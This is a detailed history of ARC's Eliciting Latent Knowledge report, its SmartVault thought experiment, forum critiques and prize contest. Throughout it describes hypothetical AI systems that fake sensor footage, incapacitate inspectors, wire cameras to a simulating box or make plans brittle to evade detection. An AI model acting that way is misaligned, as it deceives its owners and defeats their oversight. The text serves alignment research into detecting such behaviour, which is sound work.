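# How the 2021 Eliciting Latent Knowledge Report Spread, and What Its Retellings Changed

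## The problem as the report states it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. A trained model may work out facts that never show up in its ordinary outputs. Solving ELK means training the model to report those facts when asked, even when nobody can check the answer. The name and the standard statement of the problem come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment research organization, published as a Google document in December 2021. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote it for ARC with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

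The report is a 106-page PDF with 114 footnotes, and appendices fill nearly half of it. Shorter versions soon followed in contest rules, summaries, newsletter items, and critical posts. Several of the qualifications that matter most when comparing those versions with the original are in its footnotes and appendices, so the original is worth reading slowly.

### A vault, a camera and a search

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (machinery that a computer can move). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the machinery to stop a skilled thief, so the owner trains an AI to operate it.

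The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the building carries out those actions. People mark the forecasts that look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search, which readers can picture as brute force, then tries a large number of action sequences, and the building executes the one whose forecast the second model scores highest. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow. Many are far too complicated, but the design can still use them because people judge only the predicted footage.

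The loop evaluates only predicted footage of the diamond, though, not the diamond itself. A sequence of actions that stops the thief produces footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does one that lets someone swap in a fake or put a false screen in front of the camera. The search scores them the same. If deception is easier to arrange than defense, or produces a slightly better picture, the search will settle on deception, even without any malice.

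Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add sensors, such as more cameras, cameras that watch each other, and more attentive evaluators, but they will not rely on this. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and they dislike the prospect of the owner endlessly buying equipment to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. In a footnote, they count a human inspector who visits the vault as one more sensor, and worry about AI systems that incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report themselves. They also don't think it safe to assume that everyone will refrain from building such systems, because somebody will have a strong incentive to build them if searching over incomprehensible plans turns out to work very well.

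Their alternative relies on information already inside the predictor. Suppose a plan involves hacking the camera. To forecast correctly what the hacked camera will show, the predictor must take the hack into account, but the owner has no access to that information. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The authors put "knows" in quotation marks, and they are careful to focus on facts about the outside world, such as whether a camera is showing the real room, rather than on what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They later blur this distinction a little by calling the reporter they want "honest".

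If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer drawn from that information, they could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without having to understand how the trick worked.

### Two reporters that look the same in training

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first figuring out what is going on, then turning the result into video. The reporter is an extra output, or "head", that branches off after the first stage and is supposed to answer questions put to it in words. They acknowledge in a footnote that real networks need not divide so neatly.

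The most interesting questions to ask the reporter are about elaborate plans, but these have no trustworthy labels because human evaluators would often get the answers wrong. The baseline strategy, which most people would try first, is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these clips, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will keep answering correctly when a much stronger AI is in charge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this hope as plausible on its face, because the predictor already contains an understanding of the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words.

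To show how the hope could fail, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the inside of the predictor as a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probabilities for one variable depend on the value of another. Once the values of some variables are fixed, the net implies probabilities for all the rest, and working these out is called inference. In the report's test case, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. The human labeler has a Bayes net too, with familiar variables such as where the diamond is, and infers their values from the actions and both parts of the video.

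Two quite different reporters fit this setup.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. In the report's example, the predictor has a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator checks which points hold the diamond and sets the human variable to match. If the predictor's variables place the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator reports that, even if the video looks reassuring.

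The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast video, runs them through a copy of the human's inference, and returns the conclusion a human would reach. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the simulator fills in what the human *would* believe after watching the video.

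An example with invented numbers shows why training has trouble distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator. The training data are 1,000 clips, each with the question whether the diamond is still there. In 700 it stays put, and in 300 a thief carries it off in plain view. People label all 1,000 correctly. The loss, the score that training is meant to lower, is the share of answers that disagree with the labels. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer yes 700 times and no 300 times, matching every label, so both have a loss of zero. The data therefore don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss, toward either one. The outcome depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to produce some models rather than others.

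Now suppose that in ten of the 300 thefts the thief left a good replica behind, and the fooled labelers wrote yes. The direct translator answers no on those ten clips and is marked wrong each time, for a loss of 0.01. The human simulator makes the same mistakes as the labelers and keeps its perfect score, so training now favors the wrong reporter. This happens only when the labelers' mistakes follow from what the footage looks like. If a labeler merely hit the wrong key, nothing in the clip would predict the slip, and the simulator could not copy it.

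Suppose the strong AI is then put in charge and considers 1,000 plans, 50 of which involve tampering that no person could see. The direct translator would flag all 50, while the human simulator would flag none. Worse, the search now looks for plans that produce both good footage and a reassuring answer from the reporter. If the reporter is a human simulator, any plan that would fool a person meets both criteria, so adding the reporter has made the system more complicated without protecting the owner from such plans.

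Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that any systematic labeling error favors the simulator, but they set the issue aside for most of the report because they think the tie under perfect labels is the deeper problem. They see many promising ways to reduce the error rate or tolerate the remaining errors, such as penalizing only answers that a human is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be mistaken, and rechecking the few data points with suspiciously large influence. They even describe error rates around one in a billion as potentially achievable with enough care. They also expect a training method that favored the translator under perfect labels to still favor it with a few bad ones. In the example above, if the method had a built-in preference for the translator worth 0.03 of loss, it would take more than thirty bad labels to overturn it, not ten.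 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described essentially the same counterexample years earlier in an essay called *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, put the emphasis on data quality, and the report describes the difference as a disagreement about what to work on first.

The counterexample shows only that a bad reporter can do perfectly on the training test. The authors say explicitly that it is not obvious that gradient descent would find that reporter rather than the good one. Under their method, the possibility is enough to reject the strategy.

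### The builder and the breaker

The method is a game for two players, though one person can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, some way the predictor and the human might work, in which the strategy could go wrong. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder may then ask for details, look for a contradiction in the scenario, or argue that training would produce the desired reporter after all. If the builder wins the exchange, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise, the builder has to come up with a new strategy. The SmartVault story so far is one full round, with the baseline strategy as the proposal, the two Bayes nets as the test case, the direct translator as the desired reporter, and the human simulator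 as the bad reporter.

Christiano had described the same routine in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, as alternating between inventing a plausible alignment algorithm and inventing a plausible story of how it fails. The post's first worked example is already the camera story, with a generative model that predicts footage, people who rate the predicted videos, and a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes what the cameras show.

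Neither player has to be fully precise, but it should always be possible to get more precise on demand, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal in the belief that someone could formalize it. The report describes two hoped-for endings to the game. One is a strategy that works on paper and is ready for real tests, and the other is a test case that defeats every strategy and raises doubt that ELK is possible at all.

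The breaker cannot win with just any awkward answer. To count as a counterexample, the case has to meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It would be enough, for instance, that the model can predict how people would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions that clarify the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question usually concerns something concrete that a person can easily grasp, and the situation is a central example of its kind.
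- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The typical sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The replica diamond meets every condition. A model that can predict human sentences about diamonds and rooms understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?". Removing the stone and leaving a fake is clearly theft. The model's forecast of a sparkling fake depends on the swap. A footnote gives a contrasting case, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. That may or may not be robbery, so it doesn't count as a counterexample for the breaker.

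The third condition uses the word "knows", which the authors do not formally define. An appendix gives informal signs of knowledge and leaves the final decision to human judgment. One sign is that the model's computation contains a feature that reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking is part of why the model does well at its original task. The authors argue that the lack of a definition does little harm for now, even though their method depends on deciding whether a strategy succeeds or fails, because every strategy they know of fails in cases where the model clearly knew the fact. They would count it as major progress if the only remaining failures were debatable ones.

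### What the authors do and do not claim

The report also limits ELK to unambiguous questions. What it calls the narrow version of the problem covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and that would have one clear answer for anyone who saw what had happened. The reporter therefore does not have to teach people new concepts. An appendix illustrates the limit with two examples. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between one and ten, and Bob says seven because tiny machines in his brain have nudged some neurons. The reporter may attribute this answer to chance, since a person would expect no further explanation for a random number. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but someone has hollowed out that part of his brain and a machine is producing the word. A person would assume that Bob learned the answer in school,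 and the reporter must not confirm this, because it is plainly false.

Narrow ELK might never reveal some quite alarming things, such as a carefully designed advertisement that turns its viewer into a devotee of paperclips five years later, without any step the viewer would find suspicious. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches other possible ways to deal with such manipulation but describes them as far from settled. It still says there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive and well and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they ultimately want. If it has become a borderline question whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

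The authors want a strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject one if they find a single plausible scenario in which it fails, "regardless of how likely that is". They fear that a method that works up to about human level may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because one can test an idea on a simplified example in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment (the report contains no experiments). A counterexample in the report is therefore not a prediction that a strategy will fail in practice, and the authors leave open the possibility that the baseline strategy will work on real systems. In an appendix on what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI tomorrow, they suggest training a varied set of reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any one of them reports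 tampering. They think it plausible that such measures would handle the straightforward cases. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

The formal problem statement, in an appendix, also limits computation. A solution must use a similar amount of computation to the ordinary training run it replaces, and the finished model must run about as fast and do its original job about as well. Much of the argument depends on this limit. One strategy in the report has AI assistants educate the human labelers until they understand as much as the predictor does, so that no tampering could get past them. The breaker replies that this could take too much computation, because a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a successor of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, that merely predicts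 the fold. Without the limit, that reply fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) confirmed this reading in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest that opened within weeks of the report. It expected that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or help, but not within the computation available.

Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net as a test case and do not believe that neural networks are Bayes nets. They say that any real model will reason in a messier way, with rules of thumb, several kinds of internal model and algorithms nobody has thought of. But a predictor that does inference in a Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a strategy meant for the worst case has to work on it. They also claim, which is more open to dispute, that a realistic messy predictor will probably do something similar to this inference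 some of the time, and that the mess will not make an honest reporter easier to train. They had tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied. The contest rules repeat that the Bayes net is "just one test case" and that the training strategies do not depend on it.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge concentrates on one sub-problem of ELK, ontology identification. An ontology is a way of dividing the world into things and properties, and the task is to find which parts of the model's ontology correspond to human concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". The textbook illustration is an AI that represents only atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. The report uses this case for simple examples but describes it as unlikely ever to occur in so clean a form. Its main concern is a messy mismatch that a person would not recognize as a higher or lower level of description,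 or as a set of abstractions at all.

ELK covers more than ontology identification. A predictor might contain learned optimizers, meaning that it runs its own searches or training processes internally, and these could build up knowledge that a reporter attached to the outer model would miss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives some preliminary ideas about this case in an appendix that it advises most readers to skip. It starts with ontology identification because that looks like the base case on which the rest would build, though it estimates that ontology identification might be 50% of the outstanding difficulty, or 5%. ARC's contest rules accordingly let entrants ignore learned optimizers already in the predictor, but not any that their own training scheme might encourage.

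The rest of the main text consists of further rounds of the game. Some strategies try to build better training data, so that a reporter that merely imitates people would get answers wrong and score worse. Others accept that the data may never separate the two reporters and add a regularizer, a training penalty meant to be higher for the human simulator. The breaker has a reply to every strategy, though *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some of the replies as much weaker than others.

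The report opens by saying that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years, and a closing appendix discusses them. The report traces ontology identification to an earlier paper, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, and asks readers who find ELK important to give significant credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group that had long been interested in the question. It calls the "pointers problem", which the researcher John Wentworth had worked on, essentially equivalent to ontology identification. The report claims only to offer a more precise discussion of the problem, of possible approaches to it and of why it seems hard. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short notice announcing the document, makes the same limited claim.

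They explain their new name in a footnote. They had considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other alignment researchers, some of them at MIRI, they decided that the differences in focus were large enough to justify a new term. They also wanted one more evocative for people who think mainly about machine learning.

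## The shared document, its draft readers and the forum questions

Christiano and colleagues made the first simplification in the report's history themselves. They mention in a late footnote that an earlier version covered more ways a model or a person might reason, including deduction in propositional logic, where a reasoner derives new sentences from old ones by fixed rules. They kept only the Bayes net because, as far as they could tell, none of the other cases changed the picture. Cotra later gave a plainer reason on the forum, that a single running example kept the document shorter and clearer. It probably did, but readers can easily mistake a single example for the theory, and at least four people in the forum discussion did so to some degree.

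### The draft and its readers

Cotra started on the report in late November or early December 2021 and logged about 100 hours on it. Cotra described the job as mainly making the text readable for a wider audience, by asking naive questions and making sure the text answered them. ARC released the report on 14 December, so Cotra's work on it before release took about three weeks at most.

The acknowledgments thank Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman "and especially Holden Karnofsky" for discussions and comments. Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, has described how one of his comments changed the report. The draft mentioned some very basic steps that might seem to solve the problem but didn't explain how they would fail, so Karnofsky asked why they wouldn't work. The authors had expected readers to see the answer for themselves. They had treated "the video would fool a person" as equivalent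 to "the video would still fool a person who also knew the actions and had as much AI help as possible", though these are quite different claims. They revised the text to make the failure explicit.

In the published version, Christiano and colleagues get from the weaker claim to the stronger one in stages. They suppose that the operator who planned the tampering labels the clip, instead of a bystander, and that the camera has 100 software flaws a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. A bystander checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the bystander now gives an answer that doesn't match the operator's label, so training pushes against it.

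But a reporter could keep the human's concepts and search more thoroughly than any human would. It would check all 100 flaws, find number 9, and match the operator's label. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The report's example is a fact about transistors that lets someone corrupt the computer's memory under innocent-looking conditions. AI assistants could extend this limit by teaching the humans more physics, but only as far as the computing budget allows. The text now explains why a person with all the help that budget allows can still be fooled.

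One forum reader still could not follow the passage on AI assistants. Christiano replied that the bad reporter cannot simulate a human together with the assistants, because each assistant is about as capable as the AI itself, but it can make its best attempt at inference using everything the humans had time to learn. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, asked how much computation the assistants would get. Christiano said he often imagined 10 to 100 times as much as the vault's AI, which is feasible because the reporter needs far fewer training examples than the predictor. The body of the report gives no such figure, although anyone designing a strategy around assistants would want one.

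A commenter on the forum wrote that an earlier draft had raised a lot of clarifying questions and that the public version dealt with them. This was very probably Karnofsky, who recalled reviewing a draft and posting a couple more questions after release, one of which led to a further small clarification. The comment and the recollection are therefore most likely one person's account. The commenter asked whether the builder's various strategies help on balance, even if each can fail. Christiano thought that most of them do, but added that the worst-case method is poorly suited to settling such questions, which call for messier reasoning and early experiments.

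### A document instead of a paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report with the same short notice on its own website, on LessWrong (a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk) and on the Alignment Forum (a companion site for alignment research that shares posts and comments with LessWrong). LessWrong listed the notice, by Christiano and colleagues, as a one-minute read. It linked to a Google document of more than 100 pages. ARC invited questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused", to help people understand the research well enough to start doing it themselves, and mentioned that it was hiring. The discussion eventually reached about 90 comments, including a few reviews that readers added much later.

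It is unclear whether outsiders could also comment in the margins of the document. The Alignment Research Center's site sent readers to the two forums for comments and did not mention the margins. No record of outside comments in the margins has turned up.

A shared document let ARC publish within weeks of Cotra's joining and put whatever it liked in appendices, whereas machine learning conferences usually cap the main text at eight to ten pages and take months to return reviews. The report relies heavily on internal links, with the word "more" after each item in a list of contents, so readers can jump to the full argument or skip it. ARC could also correct the text at any time.

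The drawback of that last advantage is that a document its authors can edit has no fixed version. Copies from October 2025 and May 2026 are both dated December 2021, end at footnote 114, and include no list of changes. If a sentence quoted in January 2022 is no longer there, a later reader cannot tell whether the quotation was inaccurate or the document has changed.

Forum comments are better in this respect, since commenters usually mark later edits. The appendix on subtle manipulation says the AI should not steer people's values by choosing what they see. Wei Dai, a veteran of the forum, asked whether its method would also filter out a friend's good arguments. Christiano answered that it would screen out anything that significantly changes a person's values unless the person specifically wants it, and that it doesn't help someone who can't define the difference between a helpful friend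 and a manipulative one. Dai then added a line at the top of the original comment saying that it rested on a misunderstanding, and suggested that the report state the limit more clearly.

Within days, forum commenters gave much of the feedback that referees give, including sharp objections and several cases of honest confusion. But unlike referees, they couldn't insist that the answers go into the report. Three of the exchanges show what happened to the answers.

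### Misleading cameras and incomprehensible worlds

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of the setup, asked for corrections, and separated two difficulties. In what the thread came to call problem 1, the observations make a bad state of the room look like a good one, although the human judge would know what to say about the true state. In problem 2, the world has become so strange that a person would need further judgment, deliberation and understanding to decide what the right answer is. Kumar asked how much of this ELK was meant to cover. All three authors replied, and their answers differ.

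Cotra answered that ELK sets problem 2 aside but still covers thefts whose method is far beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the outcome. If a robber steals the diamond and hacks the camera with an unheard-of technology, the AI may be unable to explain the technology to anyone within the computing budget. Cotra counted this case as problem 1 because people still understand "the diamond is no longer in the room".

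Xu suspected that the two problems might be the same phenomenon, and said that ARC explicitly wanted to solve some forms of problem 2. The AI should answer questions about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets". Xu called a question narrow if the state of the world always settles it, even when no observation would reveal the answer to a human, for instance because tiny robots are filtering everything the person sees. The right answer is roughly the one a person would give if the sensors were working as intended, and Xu did not think that finding it took any further deliberation in the case of diamonds. Xu's reason for wanting such answers was that the world may become strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. Truthful answers to plain questions could help people get AI systems to keep their immediate surroundings understandable while they catch up.

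Christiano agreed with Cotra that the distinction is real and that ELK concerns problem 1, but he objected to sorting "states" into those a human understands and those a human doesn't. He argued that a particular property may be ambiguous in a particular state. If a building has one normal room and one crazy room, questions about the normal room are still easy. People also never know the full state of the world. Defining understanding as the ability to predict what follows from a state would imply that people understand hardly anything, because human predictions are almost always much worse than the predictor's.

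The three authors agree about the diamond but disagree about how to draw the boundary. Someone who read only Cotra's reply would get a narrower idea of the project than someone who read only Xu's.

Charlie Steiner, another regular writer on alignment, objected to Xu's version. What counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so treating the sameness as a fact about the stone is likely to cause problems, especially if something is optimizing. Steiner accepted picking a set of judgments on which people are broadly competent and eliciting knowledge relevant to those, but worried about assuming competence on every judgment of interest until something goes wrong. I think this is the best objection in the exchange, because the SmartVault includes an optimizer. A search over a huge number of plans, each scored by whether the diamond is "still there", will tend to find plans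 at the edge of what the phrase means.

Kumar had a different complaint about Xu's answer. Xu had said both that there is no ambiguity about whether the room contains a diamond and that there may be ambiguity about whether a human could detect it from any set of observations. To Kumar these looked like the same ambiguity, unless "any set of observations" left out active steps such as disabling the tiny robots first. Christiano admitted that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". But one can imagine a toy universe in which we know exactly which features give rise to human beliefs about diamonds and can check whether they are present, although no sequence of actions would let an inhabitant find out. Christiano was comfortable judging counterexamples without a precise definition, much as the report uses the word "knows" without one.

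The report already covered some of this. Christiano and colleagues write that evaluators can reject a plan without understanding how tampering happened, which is Cotra's caveat. They also set aside Kumar's problem 2 by excluding "deeply confusing situations" from the narrow version of ELK. Two clarifications are missing from the body of the report. Xu distinguished "the world settles the question" from "a person could find out", and Christiano pointed out that ambiguity applies to a question, not to a whole state of the world.

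### A formal version and a box that simulates the vault

Scott Viteri tried to state the problem mathematically. In his version, S is the set of possible world states, an action changes the state, a transition function T moves the world forward, and a function Camera turns each state into a picture. Many states give the same picture, so a picture of happy people does not imply that people are happy. A human can judge states but sees only pictures, and in practice guesses the state that seems most likely to have produced the picture.

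The predictor M takes an action and a picture and returns the next picture. To be accurate, it must behave as if it recovered the hidden state from the picture, applied the action, let the world run, and took a new picture. Viteri proposed working backwards by listing every hidden state compatible with the current picture, running each one forward, and seeing which of the resulting pictures best matches M's prediction.

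Suppose that only two states fit a picture of a diamond, either a real diamond or a screen in front of the camera. Shaking the pedestal would make a real diamond wobble on camera, but the picture on the screen would stay still. M predicts a still picture, so the screen gets an invented match score of 1 and the diamond gets 0. Viteri's formula exponentiates and normalizes these scores, which gives the screen a probability of about 0.73.

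Christiano agreed with the picture of the problem and with the intuition that one ought to be able to recover the hidden information. Viteri's revised version made the difficulty clear: it was unclear how anyone would have access to the true map from world states to video. If the designers could run the real world forward from each candidate state, they would hardly need the predictor. ARC's own strategies bring in the human's model, which has its own set of states and its own lossy map to pictures.

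The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, built on Viteri's comment and avoided the true state of the world altogether. Davidad assumed only that the human and the machine share the same observations and actions. In each model, a state together with an action gives a probability distribution over the next observation and the next state. Category theory then offers a common space (its name is the terminal coalgebra) in which each point stands for a complete pattern of behavior: what one would see after any series of actions. Every human state and every machine state has a place in this space, so one can measure the distance between them:

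d(s_H, s_M) = the largest value, over all actions a and permitted scoring rules U, of | E_H[U] − E_M[U] |

Here s_H is a human state and s_M is a machine state. E_H[U] and E_M[U] are the average scores the two models predict after action a. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of next observation and next state, and it must give similar numbers to pairs that are close together. The distance is the largest disagreement an adversary could expose by choosing the action and the scoring rule.

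davidad estimated the value of a machine state by averaging the values of nearby human states, each weighted by exp(−βd), where d is its distance from the machine state. Machine states far from every human state would get a large warning flag. For example, if β is 1 and a machine state lies 0.1 from "diamond safe" (worth 1) and 3 from "diamond stolen" (worth 0), the weights are about 0.90 and 0.05, and the estimated value is about 0.95.

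Christiano answered as the breaker. He described a machine state in which someone has wired the actuators and the camera to a box. The box runs a simulation of the human's own model, starting from "diamond safe", and feeds the predicted pictures to the camera. Whatever anyone does, the observations match what the human would expect of a safe diamond, so the tampered state's distance from a human state is zero. In the example it also scores 0.95, and it gets no flag because the distance is zero. Christiano credited the counterexample to an earlier MIRI paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

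Davidad had three replies. First, once the box is running, a model that foresaw it makes the same predictions as a model that believes the diamond is safe, so perhaps no hidden knowledge remains to elicit. Second, if rewards depend only on observations, the box gets no more reward than actually keeping the diamond safe, so a search starting in an untampered vault would be pushed only weakly toward the narrow path that leads to the box. Third, real events, such as somebody breaking the box, would upset a blinded system's predictions, which should make the two states distinguishable after all.

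Christiano answered the first reply by pointing to the moment of tampering. The model caused the box to be built and had to reason about the sensors to predict that change, so in that sense it knows. A human could therefore inspect whole sequences of states. But this only moves the problem to the earlier states, which also look innocent if the tampering works by a mechanism that humans don't recognize. In response to the second reply, Christiano argued that the difficulty of building the box is fixed, while the real task gets harder as the goals become more ambitious, so at some point building the box is easier. Davidad conceded this for tasks whose goal is hard to reach, but he had been thinking of the vault, where the diamond starts out safe. Christiano thought that even guarding a diamond gets harder as thieves improve.

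The third reply made the most progress. Christiano agreed that tampering which never gives any signal is pretty unrealistic, and that realistic tampering should be much easier to catch. He used the signal-free case mostly because it can be analyzed without arguing over empirical facts. He also doubted that anyone could turn the small chance of a broken box into a reliable alarm, because almost any state might eventually lead to bizarre observations.

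The report mentions the box in a footnote on an older proposal. There, Christiano and colleagues describe sensors that make one state look like another, and note that the proposal would match the tampered state to the innocent one. The body of the report omits the exchange about the box, including Davidad's question of whether any knowledge survives once the tampering is complete and the answer that the knowledge lies in the transition. It also omits Christiano's concession about how unrealistic the cleanest case is, which critics of the worst-case standard might have liked to quote.

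### Did ARC plan to train Bayes nets?

John Maxwell, who had written his own post in response to the report, approved of it from the standpoint of mainstream machine learning and raised a point about "Bayesian networks learned via" gradient descent. The phrase suggests that designers choose a Bayes net as the architecture and then fit it to data, which would have been an unusual way to build a powerful AI in 2021. Christiano clarified that ARC was not proposing to learn a Bayes net explicitly, only considering what an opaque neural network might be doing, or approximating, internally.

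Maxwell's misreading is partly understandable. The report's section on AI assistants still contains the sentence "Our predictor's Bayes net was found by gradient descent", which taken alone describes what Maxwell had in mind. An earlier passage introduces the Bayes net as a simplifying assumption, which leads to the correct reading, but a reader who skims or starts in the middle can miss it.

Other readers misunderstood the report in similar ways. One, who had only skimmed it, thought ARC was planning experiments with Bayes nets and human operators, and offered software for explaining such networks. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator who chose the post for the site's curated list, contrasted ARC's approach with work on language models. Cotra replied that any solution would still consist of training a machine learning model with some loss function, and that this model could be a language model. Cotra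 also described another test case, left out of the report, in which the model stores its picture of the world as sentences and applies logical operations to them. Ruby took the blame for the misunderstanding, saying the report had been quite clear.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked why a Bayes net was a reasonable model of human reasoning, since the report's argument for the assumption covered only the AI. Cotra replied that the worst-case argument applied to people too, because nobody would want alignment to fail for beings who did reason that way. Ngo answered that if a strategy that works for Bayes nets could still fail for other minds, then Bayes nets are not the worst case. Cotra agreed and said Bayes nets were only the breaker's first choice.

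This cleared up the confusion. The report lists the steps of the game and follows each with an illustration in parentheses. After the step in which the breaker proposes a test case, for example, the illustration is that the model and the human use different Bayes nets. Ngo, reading quickly, had taken these illustrations as explanations of the steps, which would make Bayes nets part of the rules. Ngo suggested marking them as examples to help other quick readers.

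The change would have taken two words per step, but as of May 2026 the parentheses were still as Ngo found them. The document does state directly, in footnote 80, that ARC expects neither the AI nor the human to use Bayes nets. The same footnote mentions the discarded examples, but few people who stop at the main text will see it.

Maxwell had also suggested a tournament of builders and breakers. Christiano replied that ARC was planning a narrower contest for ELK proposals.

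## The prize contest

The contest opened in the first week of January 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed ELK training strategy and planned to evaluate all entries received before 15 February. Entrants wrote their strategies in a copy of a Google Docs template and shared it with ARC. Until then, readers of the report had mostly asked about the rules of its builder and breaker game. The contest let them play as the builder, with ARC as the breaker.

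### What an entry had to do

Entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. ARC listed the nine features of the world that it had used to defeat earlier strategies. An entry qualified if it still worked when all nine held at once, so that ARC would need something new to defeat it. Entrants could also argue that some of the nine were impossible or contradicted one another.

Most of the nine work against the direct translator. The predictor's Bayes net can be as large as the breaker likes, and a single human concept can depend on a sizeable fraction of it, so translation may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation. Simulating a human takes much less by comparison. A reporter may be able to compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true. Tampering may leave no evidence that any later action could uncover, and its early steps may not resemble those of the clumsy tampering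 that people would recognize.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also told entrants how it usually attacks proposals. If a strategy trains a model on some loss function, the breaker imagines a model that gives whatever answers minimize that loss, and asks whether that model would be honest. ARC doubted that better training data alone could solve ELK. It mainly wanted entries that add a regularizer, a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure, and it held other entries to a higher standard. Anyone proposing a regularizer was supposed to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all nine features, in which it favored the direct translator.

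Any entry that met the bar earned $5,000, even if ARC had already thought of the idea. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. A vague proposal could still do well if it came with a counterexample showing why that whole category fails. ARC could also post a popular idea and its counterexample in the comments, and later entries then had to survive that counterexample too, so waiting was risky. Entrants who were unsure could email an outline and get a short verdict, such as that it might qualify but needed to address a particular issue.

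### The first proposals and how Christiano broke them

Several forum readers had already taken the builder's role before any prize was offered. In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, published just before the contest, Christiano restated ideas from Dalrymple (davidad), Kumar, Maxwell and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, and gave one or two counterexamples to each. Christiano saw two hopes behind these ideas. One was that extra sensors or experiments might expose tampering that the first camera missed. The other was that covert tampering might resemble visible tampering closely enough for people to spot it.

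The simplest idea is for the owner to install extra cameras and microphones, never train the predictor on them, and show their readings to the people who label the clips. Christiano worried that the reporter would become a better human simulator, one that predicts all the readings and then gives the conclusion a person would draw from them. The AI might also notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from the owner's past behavior.

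The next idea goes further by having the owner choose sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then use the model to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. A model with accurate information about the world may identify a new description as false and predict the reading that a dataset would list beside a false description, which doesn't help the owner. Some tampering would also defeat any sensor. Christiano imagined tiny machines that take the room's contents apart and replace them with fakes, including eggs that would make the right sound and spill yolk when cracked.

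Another proposal has a second AI design an experiment to show that something is wrong. But the experiment could do the tampering itself, and so produce evidence of trouble in a safe room. A natural fix is to count a state as suspicious only if a *short* series of actions exposes a problem. Christiano replied with a formula in which exposing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. Tampering that lasts 200 steps is easy to catch, because exposing it takes 10. Exposing 1,100 steps of tampering takes 100, which Christiano described as more than tampering from scratch would take. That isn't quite right, since the simple attempt took 200 steps. But his point holds for longer tampering. Exposing 2,200 steps takes 210, which is more than 200, so the most thoroughly corrupted room looks safer than an ordinary one.

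The second hope is that covert and visible tampering share early steps. The counterexample is an AI that makes its plan deliberately brittle. It first commits to a hash (a short fingerprint) of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its motors if it departs from them. Changing one action halfway through, to see what visible tampering would look like, stops the motors, so no tampering occurs.

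This is an extreme case, and Christiano warned readers that he was claiming only that such failures are possible. He had not tried to estimate their probability, and he didn't think anyone had expected the proposals to withstand counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center still rewarded the proposals. When it announced the contest, it gave retroactive prizes of $5,000 to Dalrymple, $3,000 to Kumar, $2,000 to Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list that new entries had to survive.

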